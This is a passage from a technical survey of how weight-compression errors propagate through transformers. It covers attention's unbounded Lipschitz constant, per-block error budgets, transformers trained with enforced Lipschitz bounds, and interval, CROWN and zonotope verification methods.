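which raises one score by δR² and lowers the other by the same amount. The scores are now 2δR² apart. With δ = 1% and R = 10 the gap is 2, and the shares move from 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.88 and 0.12.

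The table compares the resulting output error with that of a linear layer whose matrix undergoes the same change. It gives both errors as a fraction of the length of the vector (R, R), with δ = 1%.

| R | Gap between the scores | Shares after the change | Attention error | Linear-layer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 4.5% | 1% |
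| 10 | 2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 38% | 1% |
| 30 | 18 | nearly 1 and 0 | 50% | 1% |

The linear layer's relative error never exceeds ‖ΔW‖, which is 1% here. Attention's relative error is smaller than that for the shortest vectors and far larger for the longest. A more accurate compression scheme only raises the R at which the error becomes large. If δ falls to 0.01%, the shares still reach 0.88 and 0.12, but at R = 100 instead of R = 10. For any δ above zero, the switch is nearly complete at some R, so no fixed multiple of δ can bound the relative error for all inputs.

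While the gap is still small, the output error is close to δR³/√2. Two factors of R come from the score and the third comes from the values, whereas a linear layer's error grows only in proportion to R.

The example starts from an exact tie, where attention is most sensitive to changes in the scores. If the scores had started 10 apart and each had changed by at most 1, they would still be at least 8 apart, and the weaker key's share of attention could rise only from about 0.00005 to about 0.0003. This resembles the margin test for next tokens, with scores in place of logits. At large R, a head gives nearly all its attention to the highest-scoring key, so a weight error matters mainly when two keys have nearly equal scores and very different values.

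### Errors in the other two matrices

Errors in W_V and W_O are easier to handle. *Read What Matters* splits the change in a head's output into two parts, just as the earlier derivation split the change in a layer. Writing the compressed quantities with a prime,

o'_i − o_i = sum over j of (p'_ij − p_ij) v_j + sum over j of p'_ij (v'_j − v_j)

The first part contains the change in the shares, and the second contains the change in the values. If the inputs are unchanged, v'_j − v_j is ΔW_V x_j. The shares sum to one, so the second part is no longer than ‖ΔW_V‖ times the length of the longest token. The output matrix then acts on the average as an ordinary linear layer. Soltanalian likewise limits the effect of an error in the output matrix in his error budget for a single head, by assuming a maximum length for the averaged values.

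Two 4-bit matrices with equally large errors ΔW can change the output by very different amounts. An error in W_V contributes in proportion to the size of the tokens, while an error in W_Q or W_K first passes through the softmax's exponential. A bound that uses only the spectral norm of each ΔW would be the same for both.

Weight errors in earlier layers also reach attention as changes in its input tokens, which the theorem covers directly. The residual connection doesn't make the bound finite, because the factor 1 + L is infinite when L is.

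### An independent analysis

*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020), published at about the same time, describes attention as "Lipschitz-continuous" under suitable assumptions. These assumptions include a restriction on the inputs, so this does not contradict Kim and colleagues.

This method treats a sequence of tokens as a cloud of points of equal mass. Attention multiplies the mass of each point by the exponential of its score, rescales the total mass to one, and replaces the cloud with its average. The distance between two clouds is how far, on average, mass has to travel to turn one into the other (the 1-Wasserstein distance). The method can therefore compare sequences of different lengths, such as a sentence with and without one of its words. This is difficult with a Jacobian, which presumes a fixed number of inputs.

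In *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021), Vuckovic and colleagues prove that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the tokens stay in a bounded region and the exponential of the score stays above some positive number. Unrestricted dot products violate both conditions. To show that both conditions can't be dropped at once, the paper cites a counterexample from Kim and colleagues instead of constructing its own. It therefore independently confirms that the constant is finite on bounded inputs, but the negative result still rests on Kim and colleagues' 2021 proof.

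They add that a trained network satisfies both conditions automatically. This guarantees a finite constant, but Kim and colleagues point out that the constant may be too large to be useful.

### Are ordinary inputs this sensitive?

The theorem shows only that some inputs have arbitrarily large derivatives, and these inputs can be rare. In the example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, the derivative is 67 when the first token is exactly 0. When that token is 1 instead, almost all its attention goes to the token at 10, and the derivative is about 0.009. The steep region becomes narrower as R grows, because a change of about 1/(aR) in the first token shifts most of the attention.

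Kim and colleagues also searched for bad inputs. They adjusted the input of a trained attention layer to maximize the norm of the layer's Jacobian, and the norm kept increasing. They also set one token to zero, chose the others at random, and tried to recover the input of x + c·f(x) from its output, where f is attention and c is between 0.5 and 0.9. The recovery procedure is guaranteed to work if the Lipschitz constant of c·f is below 1. It failed for dot-product attention with both random and trained weights. Both results agree with the theorem, but neither measures how often text produces such inputs.

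By contrast, Vuckovic and colleagues suggest that attention may respond too smoothly to an added word. They discuss an earlier finding that a language model completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog", but they did not test whether attention's smoothness explains it.

Normalization fixes each token's length, so it rules out the zero token used in the proof, but a token's query can still be zero. A 128 × 4096 query matrix maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero, and a token of length 64 can point along any of them. All of that token's attention scores are then zero, and the derivative again depends on how widely the other tokens are spread. Normalization does limit that spread, because tokens of length 64 can be at most 128 apart.

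## What bound does a whole transformer get?

Normalization limits the length of every token vector that enters a sublayer, so compressing that sublayer can move its output only a finite distance. The recursion for residual connections, e_l ≤ (1 + L_l) · e_{l−1} + δ_l, combines these limits into a bound for the whole model. Here δ_l is the error that compressing sublayer l adds, and L_l is the sublayer's sensitivity to errors from earlier sublayers.

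### The error budget for one block

Soltanalian derives δ one operation at a time. Let B_Q, B_K and B_V be the greatest lengths of a query, a key and a value in the original model, and let η_Q, η_K and η_V be the most by which compression moves them. With m entries in a query, no score changes by more than

η_S = (η_Q (B_K + η_K) + B_Q η_K) / √m

Softmax does not enlarge this error, in the sense that the absolute changes in one token's shares add up to at most η_S. (The constant is 1 here, not the 1/2 given earlier, because the norms differ.) A head's averaged value then moves by at most

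η_V + B_V η_S

The first term is the error in the values, and the second comes from the shift in the shares. With several heads, the combined error η_Z is at most the square root of the sum of the squared head errors. After the output matrix, the error is at most ‖W'_O‖ · η_Z + ‖ΔW_O‖ · B_Z, where B_Z is an upper bound on the length of the heads' concatenated output.

For the feed-forward sublayer, leaving out bias vectors, the limit is

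‖ΔW_2‖ · H + ‖W'_2‖ · L_σ · ‖ΔW_1‖ · R

Here R bounds the length of the input, H bounds the length of the hidden vector, and L_σ is the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinear function. Soltanalian adds the attention and feed-forward errors because both sublayers in his block take the same input from the stream. In most language models, the feed-forward sublayer reads the stream after attention has changed it, so the recursion has to run once for each sublayer.

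To apply the budget to the 4-bit example, suppose the block has 32 heads with 128 entries each, a hidden layer of 16,384 ReLU neurons, and the same bell-curve weights and rounding errors as before. The right-hand column is a rough estimate that treats all weights and errors as independent.

| Quantity | Limit from the budget | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Error in one score | 370 | 0.5 |
| Error in one head's averaged value | 36,000 | below 10 |
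| The same, with the change in shares capped at 2 | 213 | below 10 |
| Error in the attention output | 4,000 | below 80 |
| Error in the feed-forward output | 430 | 43 |

The attention row already uses the cap, which holds because two sets of shares that each sum to one can differ by at most 2 in total. At 4 bits the cap alone sets the attention limit, so the budget allows for the possibility that rounding might redirect every head completely. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, so the weights would need about 12 bits before η_S fell below 2 and the score calculation began to tighten the limit. The feed-forward limit is only ten times the typical error, which is good for a worst-case bound.

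### The bound over the full depth

Budzinskiy and colleagues carry the analysis through all n sublayers of a standard transformer. Their result has the same form as the layerwise sum:

change in output ≤ sum over m of Ψ_m · Λ_{m+1} ⋯ Λ_n

Ψ_m is the new rounding error at sublayer m, and Λ_m is the factor by which that sublayer can enlarge an older error. For both, the size of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value.

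What is new is the form of Λ_m. Normalization divides a token vector by its length, so an error of fixed size does less harm in a long residual stream than in a short one. They assume that after m sublayers no token's vector is shorter than c · m^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. The stream can't grow faster than linearly, since each sublayer adds a vector of limited size. Under this assumption

Λ_m = 1 + κ / m^γ

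For a feed-forward sublayer, κ is

(8/7) · ((√d + 1)/2) · (g/c) · ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖

where g is the largest entry a normalized vector can have, by default √d. For attention, the norms of W_V and W_O replace those of W_1 and W_2. A further factor, which contains the norms of W_Q and W_K and the square of g, replaces 8/7. It is the local Lipschitz constant of attention on inputs of limited size.

The table below gives the product of the factors Λ_m for an error made in the first of 96 sublayers, assuming every sublayer has the same κ.

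| Growth of the residual stream | κ = 1 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none (γ = 0) | 4 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10⁹⁸ |
| with the square root of depth (γ = 1/2) | 5 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| in proportion to depth (γ = 1) | 49 | 3 × 10¹² |

The bound is much smaller if the stream grows, but it is usable only if κ is also small. If the stream doesn't grow, κ must shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the bound from exploding, and Budzinskiy and colleagues note that weights this small impede training. If the stream grows with the square root of depth, which they describe as typical early in training, κ only has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Developers have scaled the initial weights of the output matrices this way since GPT-2. If the stream grows in proportion to depth, the bound grows polynomially in n, and at least as fast as n², whatever κ is.

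Shrinking the output matrices of a trained model may not reduce the relative error. If scaling down W_O and W_2 by some factor shrinks the stream in the same proportion, then c shrinks too and the factor cancels out of κ, so only the absolute error falls.

The theorem drops terms that contain the square of the rounding error, which is reasonable for 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. At 4 bits, the relative errors are too large to ignore those terms, so the formula is no longer a sound bound. The theorem also assumes that all blocks have the same weight norms and that the lower limit on the stream's length holds for the given input.

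### The test on GPT-2 XL

Budzinskiy and colleagues tested this theory on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, and on a randomly initialized copy. They ran 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens in 32-bit arithmetic and treated a 64-bit run as exact. This measures 32-bit rounding error, which is far smaller than the error from low-bit quantization.

The norm products in the formula were large in both models, and 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude larger in the trained one. This makes κ much greater than 1, and the paper calls the worst-case bound "practically vacuous". The norms are large partly because trained models often have a massive outlier, a single coordinate of the stream that is far larger than the rest. A bound that uses this structure replaces some of the norms with much smaller ones, but the paper does not claim that it is tight.

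In the random model, the measured error grew as the exponential of depth to about the power 0.24, while the theory predicted a power of 0.4. In the trained model, the error stayed far below the bound but grew exponentially, though slowly, while the theory predicted polynomial growth. The paper suggests that this mismatch may arise because the theory assumes identical blocks, whereas the size of trained weights varies with depth.

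The prediction about scaling was more accurate. Multiplying the output matrices by a constant changed the random model's error in proportion, while its relative error followed the same course through the layers. The trained model behaved the same way, except between factors of 2 and 5, where its residual stream's pattern of growth changed.

### Changing the attention formula

When a bound is vacuous, one option is to build a transformer that is easier to bound. Kim and colleagues propose replacing dot-product attention with L2 attention, which uses the negative squared distance between query and key as the score and computes queries and keys with the same matrix.

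The earlier example with three tokens at 0, R and −R shows why this helps. With scores of −a(x_i − x_j)² and values equal to the tokens, the derivative at the zero token is

(1 + 4u e^{−u}) / (1 + 2e^{−u}),  where u = aR²

This derivative never exceeds about 1.65, whatever R is, whereas with dot products and a = 1 it was about 6,700 at R = 100. Distant tokens still have values far from the average, but their shares shrink much faster than their distance grows. The peak does grow with the number of tokens, roughly as its logarithm. With 1,000 tokens split between R and −R, it is about 9.

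L2 attention is less flexible than dot-product attention. Because its queries and keys share a matrix, each token is at distance zero from itself, so it can't give another token more attention than it gives itself, as it could in a dot-product head. The constant also contains the norms of the weight matrices, so the product over depth can still be large even though L2 attention makes each factor finite.

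### Changing the residual connection

Even with well-behaved sublayers, the ordinary residual connection multiplies the bound by 1 + L at every step. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, adopt two changes from the modular norm, a framework that Large and colleagues published in 2024. The first replaces the sum with a weighted average:

h ← (1 − 1/n) · h + (1/n) · G(h)

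where n is the number of residual connections. If G has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole step, and depth no longer matters.

The second change divides attention scores by m instead of √m. Transformers use √m because the dot product of two random vectors with m entries of size 1 is typically about √m. But the dot product can reach m if the vectors are aligned, and a worst-case bound has to allow for that. Large and colleagues prove that with the new scaling, the attention formula has a Lipschitz constant of 1 as a function of its queries, keys and values, provided these have a root-mean-square norm (length divided by the square root of the number of entries) of at most 1. Queries, keys and values all come from the same stream, so the design also divides the output by 3.

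This limits how strongly attention can favor one token. If queries and keys have an RMS norm of at most 1, every score lies between −1 and 1, so no token's attention weight can be more than e², or about 7.4, times another's. Among 1,000 tokens, the largest possible weight is 0.7%. A head can pick out one earlier word only if its norms are allowed to exceed 1 or its scores are multiplied by a further constant, and either change raises the bound again.

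LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, uses a related approach. It subtracts the mean from each vector without dividing by the vector's length, compares the directions of queries and keys instead of their dot products, and gives each sublayer a small learned weight in the residual sum. It sets the norms of the weight matrices at the start of training but doesn't constrain them afterwards. Computing a direction requires dividing by a length, so the formula needs a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code sets ε to zero, which may leave no finite bound.

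Their own version used ε = 10⁻⁶ and gave a bound of about 10¹³⁰. Most of this comes from the attention formula. With their values and every weight norm set to 1, LipsFormer's theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant of one attention sublayer at about 4 × 10⁸. With a typical residual weight of 0.5, twelve such sublayers alone contribute a factor of about 10⁹⁹.

### Training with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues wanted a bound that holds throughout training. They removed layer normalization, changed the residual connections and attention as described, and divided GELU by its maximum slope of 1.1289 so that its Lipschitz constant is 1. After every training step, they adjusted each weight matrix to keep its norm near or below a chosen limit. This norm is a rescaled spectral norm, the largest possible ratio of the output's RMS norm to the input's.

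Several methods can enforce the limit on a weight matrix's largest singular value. Spectral normalization rescales the whole matrix. "Spectral soft cap" uses a polynomial to reduce the large singular values while leaving small ones almost unchanged, and "spectral hard cap" approximates cutting off singular values at the limit. In the experiments, these methods worked best with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum norm. Each step can therefore increase the matrix's norm by only a known amount, which a known amount of shrinkage can cancel.

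They compute the Lipschitz bound from the weight norms in two passes.

1. Bound the activations. The token embeddings start with an RMS norm of at most 1. Each sublayer can multiply the norm by at most the product of its two relevant matrix norms, W_V and W_O for attention or W_1 and W_2 for the feed-forward part. The residual average combines this with the norm of the existing stream.
2. Bound the Lipschitz constant. If the constant before a sublayer is K and the sublayer's own constant is L, the constant afterwards is at most (1 − 1/n)K + (1/n)KL. For the attention formula, L depends on the activation limits, because its constant is the larger of 1 and ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖).

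The first pass is necessary because this model has no normalization to fix the length of attention's input.

The method worked well at small scale. A character-level model of Shakespeare's text, with two million parameters and three blocks, had a bound below 2 and reached 60% accuracy. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline that was trained for longer, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

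They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text, starting from a highly optimized version of GPT-2.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized GPT-2 baseline | none | 0.7 billion | infinite | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Modular-norm baseline | none | 0.7 billion | infinite | 37.4% | 1,464 |
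| LipsFormer | none | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The same redesigned model diverged during training when its weights were not limited, so the constraint keeps training stable, as normalization normally does. But with a bound of 10, the model reached only a little over half of the baseline's accuracy. A model that matched the baseline needed four times as many training tokens and had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, even though no activation exceeded 160 in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

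The model with a bound of 10 shows how much a small constant would limit the effect of compression. If every matrix has a norm of 1 and a relative error of ε, then to first order, compression changes a feed-forward output by at most 2ε and an attention output by at most 4ε/3. Each change is added to the stream with a weight of 1/24, and later sublayers don't enlarge it, so the stream changes by at most 2ε in total. The final matrix multiplies this change by 8 and adds its own error, so the logits change by at most 24ε. For ε = 1% this is 0.24, which is modest for a model of 24 sublayers.

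However, this bound limits the RMS norm of the change in the logits, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, a single logit could in principle take the whole change and move by about 54. Using the margin test would require bounding individual logits through the rows of the final matrix instead of converting from the RMS norm. The guarantee would also cover only models trained this way from the start, not existing models that somebody wants to compress.

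### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

The model has 24 residual connections, one for each of its 12 attention and 12 feed-forward sublayers. If every weight norm equals the limit of 16, the two passes are easy to repeat by hand.

In the first pass, each feed-forward sublayer multiplies the limit on a token's RMS norm by 23/24 + 256/(24 × 1.1289), or about 10.4. Each attention sublayer, with its factor of 1/3, multiplies it by about 4.5. After twelve sublayers of each kind, the limit has risen from 1 to about 10²⁰.

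In the second pass, the feed-forward factor is again about 10.4. The attention factor is about 16⁴a²/24, or 2,700a², where a is the activation limit at that point. Two of the four factors of 16 come from the matrices on either side of the attention formula. The other two, along with a², come from the lengths of the values and queries.

| Source | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward sublayers | 12 |
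| Attention, if its inputs had norm 1 | 41 |
| Growth of the activation limit, squared inside attention | 221 |
| Total | 274 |

The estimate is ten orders of magnitude above the reported bound, so some norms or scales in the trained model must have been smaller than assumed here. At a limit of 8, the same arithmetic gives 10¹³⁷, and the reported bound with spectral normalization is 10¹³⁴, so the proportions should be about right.

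Feed-forward sublayers directly contribute less than 5% of the bound's exponent, and attention contributes the rest. Feed-forward sublayers also raise the activation limit, which attention then squares, and this indirect effect accounts for about 134 of the 221 orders of magnitude in the third row. A network with the same feed-forward sublayers and no attention would have a bound of about 10¹².

(The published formula for the feed-forward constant contains a small slip. It divides by 1.1289 even though the rescaled GELU already has a constant of 1. Correcting it would raise the bound by a factor of less than 5.)

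The first pass's bound on a token's RMS norm is also far above the observed activations. The bound is 10²⁰, but no single entry exceeded 160, and the RMS norm of a vector can't exceed its largest entry. If one could prove that 160 is a true limit for all inputs of interest, the second pass would give a local constant of around 10¹⁰⁰, which is over 160 orders of magnitude smaller but still vacuous. Better activation limits alone won't make the bound useful, because the method also assumes that every sublayer stretches the error by the maximum amount in the worst possible direction.

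### Comparing bounds with what happens

If each of 80 blocks could increase an error by up to 50%, the bound on its total growth would exceed a factor of 10¹⁴, but the error in a trained model may grow far less than that on ordinary text.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, provide a comparison for language models, although the error they study does not come from compression. They fine-tuned models to carry out graph algorithms in several written steps. An early mistake becomes part of the input for later steps, so the final step's loss is higher than if the model had read correct earlier steps. They bound this increase using products of Jacobian norms across the steps.

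The bound was about 8 times the measured gap for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was 100,000 to a million times the gap for a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion. In all three models, the bound followed the growth of the loss over up to six steps. The theorem requires the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs, but Li and colleagues used the largest in their dataset. Their computed values are therefore not sound bounds, and sound ones could only be larger.

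The difference between a ratio of 8 for one model and a million for another, on the same kind of task, mostly reflects the method. These figures are not evidence that the Llama and Gemma models are 100,000 times more fragile. The same bound can still be useful as a relative measure. Li and colleagues trained models with shorter reasoning chains and with gradients computed on a quantized copy. This lowered their amplification measure by a factor of 3 to 8 and raised average accuracy by 3.5%.

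If the compressed model picks a different token from the original at some step, the two models read different text from then on, and a bound for a single shared input no longer applies. Until then, both models read the same tokens, so under greedy decoding, passing the margin test at every step ensures that they generate the same text.

### Why a loose bound is not evidence of a fragile model

A Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on a model's sensitivity. A small bound proves that the model is stable, but a model with a large bound could still have any degree of stability.

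Rescaling the weights can make the bound arbitrarily large without changing the function. For example, suppose a network has two neurons, both weight matrices are the identity, and ReLU acts between them. The product of the norms is 1. Multiplying the weight into the first neuron by 1,000 and dividing the weight out of it by 1,000 leaves every output unchanged, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But the first matrix now has a norm of 1,000 and the second still has a norm of 1, so the bound is 1,000 times larger.

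Rescaling like this can affect compression, because a rounding step wide enough for the weight of 1,000 would round the other neuron's weight of 1 to zero. The resulting error can be measured in ΔW. Rescaling does not change the original network's sensitivity to its input, even if the product of norms changes.

The results on web text also do not support treating a large bound as a sign of fragility. The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is as accurate as the unconstrained baseline, which has no finite bound, and its activations are far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that small activations might make low-precision arithmetic easier, but they had tested this only by using an 8-bit format for some of the matrix multiplications in training.

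Some evidence suggests that a network with a smaller bound can in fact be less sensitive. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy, about 45%, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept its accuracy under larger deliberately chosen changes to the images. Both networks had only three layers and they were trained differently, so this result does not show that their actual sensitivities differ by anything like the factor of 500 between their bounds.

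To show that a model is fragile, one has to exhibit a large change in its behaviour, as Kadadekar did by measuring lost refusals.

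## Can interval and abstract-interpretation methods do better?

A product of norms uses one number per layer, so it can't reflect which weights cancel or which neurons are switched off. If a neuron's input lies between −5 and −3 for every text under consideration, ReLU returns zero and a small error from earlier layers stops there, but the bound still counts that error in full.

Abstract interpretation keeps some of this information. It uses the actual weights and a stated region of inputs, and runs the network on sets that enclose all possible values instead of single values. The main methods differ in the shape of these sets.

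### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper value for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose each input entry x_j lies within r_j of a centre c_j, and each weight lies within D_ij of its original value w_ij. Output i then lies within

sum over j of (|w_ij| r_j + D_ij |c_j| + D_ij r_j)

of the value computed from the centres. The three terms match the split by Song and colleagues into WΔx, ΔWx and ΔWΔx, but here each neuron gets its own limit. ReLU is easy to handle because it never decreases, so one simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

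Each weight's interval has to contain its original value and every compressed value of interest. For rounding to the nearest grid value, the interval extends half a step on either side of the original weight. For pruning, it runs from zero to the original weight. If the top token's lowest possible logit is above every other token's highest possible logit, that token has the highest logit in every model whose weights lie within the intervals.

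Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, use interval weights to account for an attacker who can alter part of a model's training data. For each weight, they compute an interval that contains every value training could then have produced. They certify a prediction with the same comparison of lowest and highest logits. The extra computation is modest, since multiplying two interval matrices takes at most four times as long as an ordinary multiplication.

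The result is useful only if the intervals are narrow. In the 4-bit example, a typical output of the first matrix has size 1.28 but can move by up to 23, so the intervals almost never determine a neuron's sign, and ReLU blocks almost none of the possible change. Pruning gives somewhat narrower intervals. If each weight in the smaller half may be either kept or set to zero, an output can move by up to about 5.3.

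The intervals then widen with depth. Even if the next matrix is known exactly, it multiplies each interval's half-width by the sum of the absolute weights in a row, about 65 here. ReLU halves the width of an interval centred on zero, which leaves a factor of about 33 per layer, compared with a spectral norm of 2.6. Over nine further layers, the interval bound grows by a factor of about 5 × 10¹³ and the norm bound by about 5,400. For wide, dense layers, intervals can therefore give a far worse bound than norms, even though they use more information about the weights.

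### Lost relations between neurons

The growth is so fast because intervals don't include information about how the values of different neurons are related. Suppose a neuron's value x lies between −2 and 4, and a later layer computes ReLU(x) − x. The result is 0 when x is positive and −x, which is at most 2, when x is negative, so the true range is 0 to 2.

If x lies between −2 and 4, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 4. To bound ReLU(x) − x, interval arithmetic subtracts these ranges as if they were unrelated, which gives −4 to 6. This interval is sound but five times as wide as the true range, 0 to 2, because its endpoints pair values of ReLU(x) and x that can't occur together.

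Residual connections create this situation in every sublayer, because the stream h and the sublayer's output G(h) depend on the same vector. Adding their intervals assumes that both errors point the same way, as the factor 1 + L does in the norm-based bound.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation encloses each nonlinear function between two linear functions of its input. For ReLU on the range −2 to 4, the upper line joins the two endpoints, and the lower line can be any αx with α between 0 and 1:

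αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 2x/3 + 4/3

Subtracting x from all three parts gives an upper limit of 4/3 − x/3, which is never above 2. With α = 1 the lower limit is 0, so the method recovers the exact range. With α = 0 the lower limit is −x, which is also sound but much looser, since it can be as low as −4.

CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts from an output and substitutes these linear limits backwards through the layers until the output is enclosed between two linear functions of the input. It looks for the largest and smallest values in the input region only after terms that contain the same neuron have cancelled.

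Sosnin and colleagues extend CROWN to interval weights. The coefficients of CROWN's linear bounds are products of weights, so they become intervals too, and the final range is computed with interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic again loses some of the relations between quantities, so with interval weights CROWN is not always tighter than plain intervals.

Suppose an uncertain weight between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplies an input of 10, two neurons copy the result, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0. Forward interval propagation bounds it between −2 and 2, while backward substitution cancels the copies and gives 0.

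Forward intervals can be tighter than backward substitution when the uncertain weight comes last. For example, if the first layer subtracts one input of 10 from another and the second multiplies the difference by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, forward intervals compute 10 − 10 first and get exactly 0. Backward substitution multiplies the weights first, which gives coefficients of 0.9 to 1.1 and −1.1 to −0.9. It then treats the two coefficients as independent and returns −2 to 2. Sosnin and colleagues found that CROWN tended to be tighter in deeper networks and that intervals were sometimes tighter in shallow, wide ones, so they compute both and keep the tighter limit for each value.

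For a network of m layers with n neurons each, the work grows as m·n² for interval methods and as m²·n³ for CROWN. With 64 layers of 4,096 neurons, m²·n³ is about 260,000 times m·n².

Sosnin and colleagues experimented on much smaller networks than that. One classified retinal scans using two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons, and only the dense layer changed during the training they analysed. When the attacker could alter only labels, they could certify that this training still improved accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 of the 6,000 examples in each batch had wrong labels. Interval weights can therefore give a useful guarantee when only the last part of a small network is uncertain. They also report that larger models gave looser guarantees, and cite earlier findings that both kinds of bound tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

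### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each of which lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, x is 1 + 3e₁. A linear layer just multiplies and adds the coefficients, so it loses nothing. ReLU adds a new error term for the gap between two parallel lines that enclose it:

ReLU(x) = 4/3 + 2e₁ + (2/3)e₂

Subtracting x leaves 1/3 − e₁ + (2/3)e₂, which lies between −1.33 and 2.

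| Method | Range for ReLU(x) − x |
|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 2 |
| Intervals | −4 to 6 |
| Zonotope | −1.33 to 2 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | −4 to 2 |

Weight errors are harder to represent this way than input errors. Multiplying an uncertain weight by an uncertain input gives products of error terms, which a zonotope can't represent, so the method has to bound each one and replace it with a new error term.

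For a single known token vector, one error term per output exactly describes the errors in the first matrix's outputs, because each weight affects only one output and the errors are therefore independent. But the same weights act on every token. Recording that the errors in two tokens' outputs come from the same weights would take a separate term for each weight, or 16.8 million terms for one 4096 × 4096 matrix. Merging the terms saves memory but discards the information about how the errors in different tokens are related.

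### One attention score

Attention compares tokens with each other, so losing this relation matters. If a head's queries and keys each have 64 entries, all equal to 1, the products sum to 64, and dividing by 8 (the square root of 64) gives a score of 8. With two such keys, each gets half of the attention.

Now let every factor vary by 1%. Each product lies between 0.9801 and 1.0201, so each score lies between about 7.84 and 8.16, and the two scores can be up to 0.32 apart. The first key's share is lowest when its own score is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum:

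1 / (1 + exp(0.32)) = 0.42

By symmetry, the highest share is 0.58. If every factor varies by 10% instead, the scores can be 3.2 apart and the share lies between 0.04 and 0.96, a range too wide to tell us much about which token the head attends to.

These ranges treat all the factors as independent, but both scores use the same query. The gap between the scores is therefore the query times the difference between the two keys. With 10% errors, the gap is at most 1.1 × 0.2 × 8 = 1.76 instead of 3.2.

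If the two keys are equal because they come from identical token vectors, and only the weights are uncertain, the keys stay equal after compression because any change in the key matrix affects both in the same way. The split therefore stays at exactly one half.

| Relations that the analysis keeps | Share with 1% errors | Share with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.04 to 0.96 |
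| Both scores use the same query | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| Both keys also come from the same vector and weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Errors of 10% are small compared with those that interval weights allow. In the 4-bit example, a typical query entry of 1.28 can change by up to 23, or 1,800%. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would take about 12 bits, and 1% would take about 15. These guarantees would cover only the first block.

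### Bounding attention's products and softmax

To use linear relaxation on a transformer, one needs linear limits for attention's products and its softmax. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, derived the first set of these. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, a lower limit for their product is

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

This holds because the difference between the two sides is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which is never negative. A similar plane gives an upper limit. The lower plane's error is largest when both factors are at their maximum, where it equals the product of the two interval widths. With factors between 0.9 and 1.1, the error is at most 0.04. With the 4-bit intervals, which are about 46 wide, it could be about 2,100 for a product whose typical size is 1.6.

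A second lower plane touches the product at the opposite corner, and any mix (weighted average) of the two planes is also sound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that choosing the mix amounts to choosing the slope α in a ReLU relaxation, so they can reuse methods developed for ReLU networks. In the example with 10% errors, an equal mix halves the largest error to 0.02, but every mix has the same average error over the square of possible factors. The best mix thus depends on the rest of the network. The paper's faster method picks one of the two planes with a simple rule, and its slower method adjusts all the mixes by gradient descent to raise the final margin.

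Softmax is the other source of error. Shi and colleagues replace each exponential and the division with linear limits, then combine them. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that a linear upper limit built in such steps can be looser than the constant limit used in the attention example. In that example, with 10% errors, their formula for the linear limit never falls below 0.97, while the constant limit is 0.96.

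They instead write each share as the exponential of a negative log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The inner function already has the right curvature for an upper limit, so only the outer exponential needs an approximation. In the same example, the new limit is exact at both ends of the range and 0.77 at the tie, where the true share is 0.5. For use in CROWN, they replace the curve with a plane that touches it at one point, so they make only one linear approximation.

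The benefit varied widely. On a medium-sized attention network for handwritten digits, the share of images certified against pixel changes of 5/256 rose from 30.0% to 71.6%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the share of reviews certified at a radius of 0.1 rose only from 45.0% to 47.2%.

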